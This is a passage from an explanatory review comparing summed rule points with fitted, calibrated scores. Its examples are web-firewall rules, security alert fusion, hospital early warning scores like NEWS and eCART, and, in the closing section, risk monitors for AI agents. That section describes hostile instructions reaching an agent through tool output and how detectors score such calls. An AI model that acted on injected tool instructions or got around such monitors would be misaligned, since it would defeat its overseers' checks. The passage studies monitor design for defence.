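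| 4 | 60 | 68.6% | 99.4% | 99.5% |

With 20 rules, fitting the weights made no difference, probably because 7.5% of the attacks triggered none of the rules, so no choice of weights could catch them. The larger rule sets catch most of these attacks but also fire on more harmless requests, and hand-set points work poorly when that happens.

Suppose one rule fires on 90% of attacks and 0.5% of harmless requests, and an engineer adds a second that fires on 60% and 5%, independently of the first within each class. If each hit scores 5 points, a threshold of 5 now flags 5.5% of harmless requests. To get back below 1%, the team must raise the threshold to 10, which requires both rules to fire and catches only 54% of attacks. Logistic regression would give the first rule more than twice as many points as the second. The team could then flag every request that triggers the first rule and still catch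 90% of attacks.

A fitted model can also drop rules. One version of Scano and colleagues' logistic regression gave 18 rules a weight of zero and performed as well as a version that used them all. Some rules received negative weights because they fired more often on legitimate requests. A security team might prefer to set those weights to zero, since an attacker could deliberately trigger those rules to lower the total score.

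Scano and colleagues report a relative improvement of more than 45% over hand-set points at level 4. But hand-set points work best at level 1. Compared with that setting, logistic regression on all the rules reduces missed attacks from 375 to about 33 out of 5,000. This is still a large improvement, but it would barely change precision. If one request in 1,000 were an attack, 8.5% of flags would be correct with the level 1 points and 9.0% with the fitted weights, because both methods flag 1% of harmless requests.

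The random forest, which can learn combinations of rules, caught only about five more attacks than logistic regression. Adding points was therefore nearly good enough here, and the problem was the point values. Floris, Scano and colleagues (2023) note in *ModSec-AdvLearn* that a team can put the weights from a linear model straight into the firewall. They report that, on two data sets, learned weights raised detection by up to 30% and made as many as half the rules unnecessary.

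The gain could be smaller on a real website. The harmless samples came from one collection of traffic and nearly all the attacks came from elsewhere, including an automated attack tool, so a model could partly learn to tell the collections apart. Scano and colleagues split the data at random, so similar attacks from the same tool probably ended up in both the fitting and test sets. They tested only one type of attack, and an operator's real total would include hits from many other rules.

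Using equal numbers of attacks and harmless samples doesn't bias the percentages in the table, but the fitted probabilities would need correcting for ordinary traffic, where attacks are less common. The paper doesn't report calibration, so its results are evidence only for better weights.

### Different formulas for the same alerts

Canale (2026), in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, compared ways of combining security alerts in a simulated company with 35 sources of logs and 26 types of attack. With the same alerts and a limit of ten false positives a day, the formulas found these shares of attacks:

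| Formula | Attacks found |
|---|---|
| Plain sum | 2% |
| Noisy-OR | 10% |
| Noisy-OR, with a discount for rules that fire often | 49% |

A model trained on labelled attacks added another 14 percentage points.

The discount divides an alert's score by 1 + *f*/10, where *f* is the number of times its rule fires in a day. An alert that scores 0.8 from a rule that fires 90 times a day counts as 0.08. The discount requires no labelled attacks. When harm is rare, nearly all of a busy rule's hits are false alarms, so counting hits is a reasonable substitute for measuring the rule's false-positive rate.

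All three formulas in the table are close to point sums. Apart from the fading of Canale's scores over time, noisy-OR ranks cases exactly as a sum would if each alert with score *w* were worth −ln(1 − *w*) points. An alert scored 0.9 is then worth more than six alerts scored 0.3, whereas in a plain sum it is worth three. Most of the improvement from 2% to 49% therefore came from changing how much each alert counts.

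These results did not require calibration. The discounted score's Brier score was 0.24, hardly better than the 0.25 a monitor would get by assigning every action a 50% probability. Canale states that these scores rank alerts and are not probabilities.

The percentages are probably optimistic, because the simulated company had only 200 staff, faced about 35 attacks a day and logged everything. On real login records from Los Alamos National Laboratory, Canale's systems found the attackers only once when limited to 100 false positives a day.

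### A logistic version of NEWS

In *Logistic early warning scores to predict death* (2019), Chiu, Villar and colleagues did a similar test with the hospital score NEWS. They studied 13,631 patients recovering from heart surgery at four UK hospitals. Of 540,127 sets of vital signs, 4,300 (0.8%) came in the 24 hours before a death, a cardiac arrest or an unplanned return to intensive care. Chiu and colleagues fitted a logistic regression to the seven measurements that NEWS uses.

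| | NEWS | Logistic score |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC, events within 24 hours | 0.754 | 0.779 |
| AUROC, events within 6 hours | 0.813 | 0.841 |
| Observations flagged before an event (24 hours) | 17.5% | 21.2% |
| Observations flagged before an event (6 hours) | 26% | 34% |

The last two rows use a NEWS threshold of 7 and a logistic threshold with the same false-positive rate, about 2%. Over 24 hours, the logistic score flagged about 160 more of the 4,300 observations that preceded an event, with roughly the same number of false alarms. This would raise precision from about 7% to 8%.

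The model's advantage over NEWS is small but doesn't seem to come from overfitting. When Chiu and colleagues fitted the model to observations from before 2017 and tested it on later ones, its AUROC was 0.737, compared with 0.717 for NEWS.

Some of the fitted weights differ a lot from the points in NEWS. NEWS gives 1 point for a temperature of either 35.5°C or 38.5°C. In the fitted model, the odds of an event are 1.9 times as high at 35.5°C as at a normal 36.5°C, but only 1.3 times as high at 38.5°C. NEWS also gives 2 points for any extra oxygen, while the fitted model multiplies the odds by 3.7 for a low concentration and by 18.5 for a high one.

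Chiu and colleagues' logistic score differed from NEWS in its inputs as well as its weights. It used exact values where NEWS has ranges, and four categories each for oxygen and consciousness where NEWS has two. The extra consciousness categories can't have made much difference, since patients were alert in 99.7% of observations. The extra oxygen categories, which account for the amount of oxygen given, could have, because patients were receiving extra oxygen in 28% of observations. The logistic score also had the advantage of being fitted to heart-surgery patients, while NEWS is meant for nearly all adults in hospital.

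The comparison may have been biased in favour of NEWS. Unplanned returns to intensive care made up 86% of the outcomes, and doctors decide whether a patient returns. If staff were acting on NEWS totals, a high total could have caused some of the returns it appeared to predict.

The logistic score was well calibrated up to a probability of 50%. It was less accurate above that, but only 100 observations had predictions that high. NEWS doesn't give probabilities, so the logistic score has an advantage for anyone who sets an alert threshold by weighing missed events against false alarms. A hospital could get some of the same benefit with less effort by recording how often each NEWS total precedes an event. Chiu and colleagues didn't test that, so their study doesn't show how much of the advantage requires a new model.

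Naive Bayes, random forests, boosted trees and a small neural network did not perform significantly better than logistic regression. The only large improvement came from a model that used additional information about how each patient's measurements changed over time.

### Scores with more information

Several hospital scores use far more information than NEWS. *Early Warning Scores With and Without Artificial Intelligence* (Edelson, Churpek and colleagues, 2024) compared three commercial AI products (eCART, the Rothman Index and the Epic Deterioration Index) and three simple point sums on 362,926 hospital stays at seven US sites. In 4.6% of the stays, the patient died on a ward or moved from a ward to intensive care.

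| Score | Type | AUROC | Precision, moderate risk | Precision, high risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| eCART | AI | 0.895 | 17.3% | 23.3% |
| NEWS2 | Points | 0.831 | 8.7% | 15.8% |
| NEWS | Points | 0.829 | 9.5% | 19.1% |
| Rothman Index | AI | 0.828 | 6.9% | 16.6% |
| Epic Deterioration Index | AI | 0.808 | 6.3% | 14.5% |
| Modified Early Warning Score | Points | 0.757 | 8.2% | 16.9% |

The paper's summary reports an AUROC of 0.831 for NEWS, but its detailed results report that figure for NEWS2. Edelson and colleagues chose moderate-risk thresholds that caught about as many cases as a NEWS total of 5, and high-risk thresholds that matched the false-positive rate of a NEWS total of 7.

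eCART was clearly the best. At the moderate threshold, it raised alerts for 41,540 fewer patients than NEWS and missed only 66 more who deteriorated. At the high threshold, it caught 1,473 more while raising alerts for 4,809 fewer patients. One of the authors' listed affiliations is AgileMD, the company that makes eCART, so a comparison by an unconnected group would be useful.

Edelson and colleagues attribute eCART's better performance to its boosted trees and its dozens of extra inputs, especially trends. Two of its most heavily weighted inputs are the patient's highest breathing rate and lowest blood pressure in the past 24 hours, which none of the other scores uses. Edelson and colleagues didn't test the method and the inputs separately, but Chiu and colleagues gained little from using boosted trees on the NEWS measurements, which suggests that the inputs matter more.

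NEWS, which can be calculated on paper, had the second-highest precision at both thresholds, ahead of two commercial AI products, so using AI doesn't guarantee a better score. The Rothman Index had nearly the same AUROC as NEWS but much lower precision at the moderate threshold. Other hospitals may get different results. Edelson and colleagues cite two earlier studies, with different definitions of deterioration, in which the Epic index appeared to do better than NEWS.

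Models given more information than a point score don't always beat it. In *A High-Precision Time-Varying Survival Model for Early Prediction of Patient Deterioration*, Joshi, Wood and colleagues (2026) used laboratory tests, frailty, 12-hour trends and the NEWS2 total itself to predict deterioration at an English hospital. Logistic regression, random forests and boosted trees all did worse than NEWS2 alone. A survival model, which estimates the risk of an event from moment to moment, did much better. Its red alerts had a precision of 60%, compared with 16% for a NEWS2 total of 7 or more.

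That comparison exaggerates the difference because Joshi and colleagues set the red threshold at 80 to maximise precision. In their mapping, a model score of 20 performs about as well as a NEWS2 total of 7. The model also outputs a unitless score rather than a probability.

### How well have hospitals checked their scores?

Gerry, Bonnici and colleagues (2020) reviewed 95 articles for *Early warning scores for detecting deterioration in adult hospital patients*, published in the *BMJ*. They rated every study at high risk of bias. Of 84 studies that tested a score on new data, 69 measured discrimination and only 13 measured calibration. Many studies had too few patients who deteriorated, and researchers often discarded cases with missing measurements.

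Points derived from data can have these faults too. Of the 34 new scores in the review, researchers derived 29 from data, based three on expert consensus, and adapted two from existing scores. Only nine of the 34 came with enough detail to calculate an individual patient's risk.

Pospíšil, Friessová and colleagues (2026), in *Efficiency of Early Warning Scores in Adult Emergency Department and Inpatient Populations*, summarised 21 systematic reviews covering 343 studies. They found that the scores had moderate to good discrimination, but their effect on patients remained uncertain. Randomised studies showed no clear reduction in unplanned admissions to intensive care. Another 2026 review, *Does the use of National Early Warning Scores (NEWS or NEWS2)*, notes that many studies have tested the accuracy of NEWS but few have tested whether using it helps patients.

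The AUROC of NEWS ranges from 0.754 in Chiu and colleagues' heart-surgery patients to 0.88 for deaths within 24 hours in emergency departments. That gap is about twice the gap between NEWS and eCART in Edelson and colleagues' study. AUROCs from different studies are therefore weak evidence of which score is better, and researchers need to run both scores on the same cases to find out.

### Comparisons for AI agents

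For AI agents, the closest match is *STARS* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a study of "skills", which are tools that a user can install for an agent. The researchers built 3,000 records of an agent about to use a skill. A static score rates what the skill can do, such as run code. A contextual score adds up signals about the particular call, such as whether untrusted text has influenced it. The "calibrated fusion" rescales both scores to a range of 0 to 1 and takes a weighted average, with the weights tuned on 500 of the records.

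The test used 450 records with familiar kinds of attack and 450 with a kind new to the system, in which hostile instructions reach the agent through a tool's output. The table gives the area under the precision-recall curve, where higher is better, and the expected calibration error (ECE), where lower is better.

| Score | Familiar attacks: area | Familiar attacks: ECE | New attack: area | New attack: ECE |
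|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same score for every call | 0.169 | 0.321 | 0.364 | 0.438 |
| Static | 0.188 | 0.149 | 0.339 | 0.298 |
| Contextual | 0.195 | 0.216 | 0.405 | 0.289 |
| Calibrated fusion | 0.204 | 0.277 | 0.439 | 0.298 |

The fusion ranked high-risk calls best on both sets, but despite its name it wasn't the best calibrated on either. On familiar attacks, its ECE was nearly twice the static score's. A fusion with different weights had an ECE of only 0.098 on the new attack, according to Zhang and colleagues' appendix, so its calibration depends heavily on the weights.

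The gains in ranking are also modest. A reviewer who checked the top 10% of calls on the new attack (45 calls) would find 25 high-risk calls using the fusion and 24 using the contextual score. Most of the improvement over the static score therefore came from information about the particular call. Zhang and colleagues built the target from a label (allow, escalate or block) and a hand-made formula that ranks the cases within each label. Because the target isn't a probability of harm, the study also can't show whether any of these scores estimates that probability well.

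Gosmar and Dahl (2025), in *Sentinel Agents for Secure and Trustworthy Agentic AI in Multi-Agent Systems*, come closer to isolating the effect of the threshold. They had two language models rate messages between agents for five kinds of risk and applied the same fixed thresholds to both models' scores. Qwen3 8B had an F1 score of 0.56, compared with 0.88 for Gemma 4 12B. They then multiplied all of Qwen3's thresholds by 0.60, a factor they had chosen on separate messages, and its F1 rose to 0.80 with no change to the model, its inputs or the order of its scores.

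However, over half of those test messages were attacks. Lowering the thresholds raised the share of attacks caught from 40% to 69% and the false-positive rate from 1.6% to 4.1%. If one message in 1,000 were an attack, the same change would reduce precision from about 2.4% to 1.7% and lower F1 instead of raising it.

Gosmar and Dahl also tested extra rules that can flag a message by themselves. As with the firewall, the value of a rule depended on what the rest of the monitor already detected. Adding four text-matching rules to Gemma caught no additional attacks and raised false positives from 57 to 84 out of 500 harmless messages. The same rules, together with a check on senders' behaviour, helped the weaker Qwen3 catch 59 more attacks but added 47 false positives.

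*On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* (2026) compared detectors that differed in both method and input. An off-the-shelf scanner for tampered tools caught 15.9% of malicious agent sessions with a false-positive rate of 16.3%, which is no better than chance. A boosted-tree detector caught 93.6% with a false-positive rate below 5%. But the trained detectors used information from the operating system about what happened during the session, so the result is weak evidence about whether fitted weights are better than hand-set ones. Another detector, based on the language model Qwen, gave so many sessions the same confidence score that it caught only 0.7% of malicious sessions when the false-positive rate was kept below 5%.

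No published study appears to compare summed rule points with calibrated probabilities on real agent traffic. Anthropic's error rates for real tool calls come from a language-model classifier. *NEXUS* calibrates a logistic model for agents, but it uses synthetic plans and does not compare the model with a point sum.

A team with labelled logs could run the missing comparison in stages. It would start with its existing point totals and thresholds, then convert each total to an observed rate of harm and choose new thresholds based on its costs. Any saving at this stage comes from calibration, because the ranking is the same. The team would then fit new weights to the same rule hits, and finally add new information, such as the agent's recent actions. If it calibrates each new version and tests all versions on the same later actions, it can measure each stage's benefit by the change in total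 cost.
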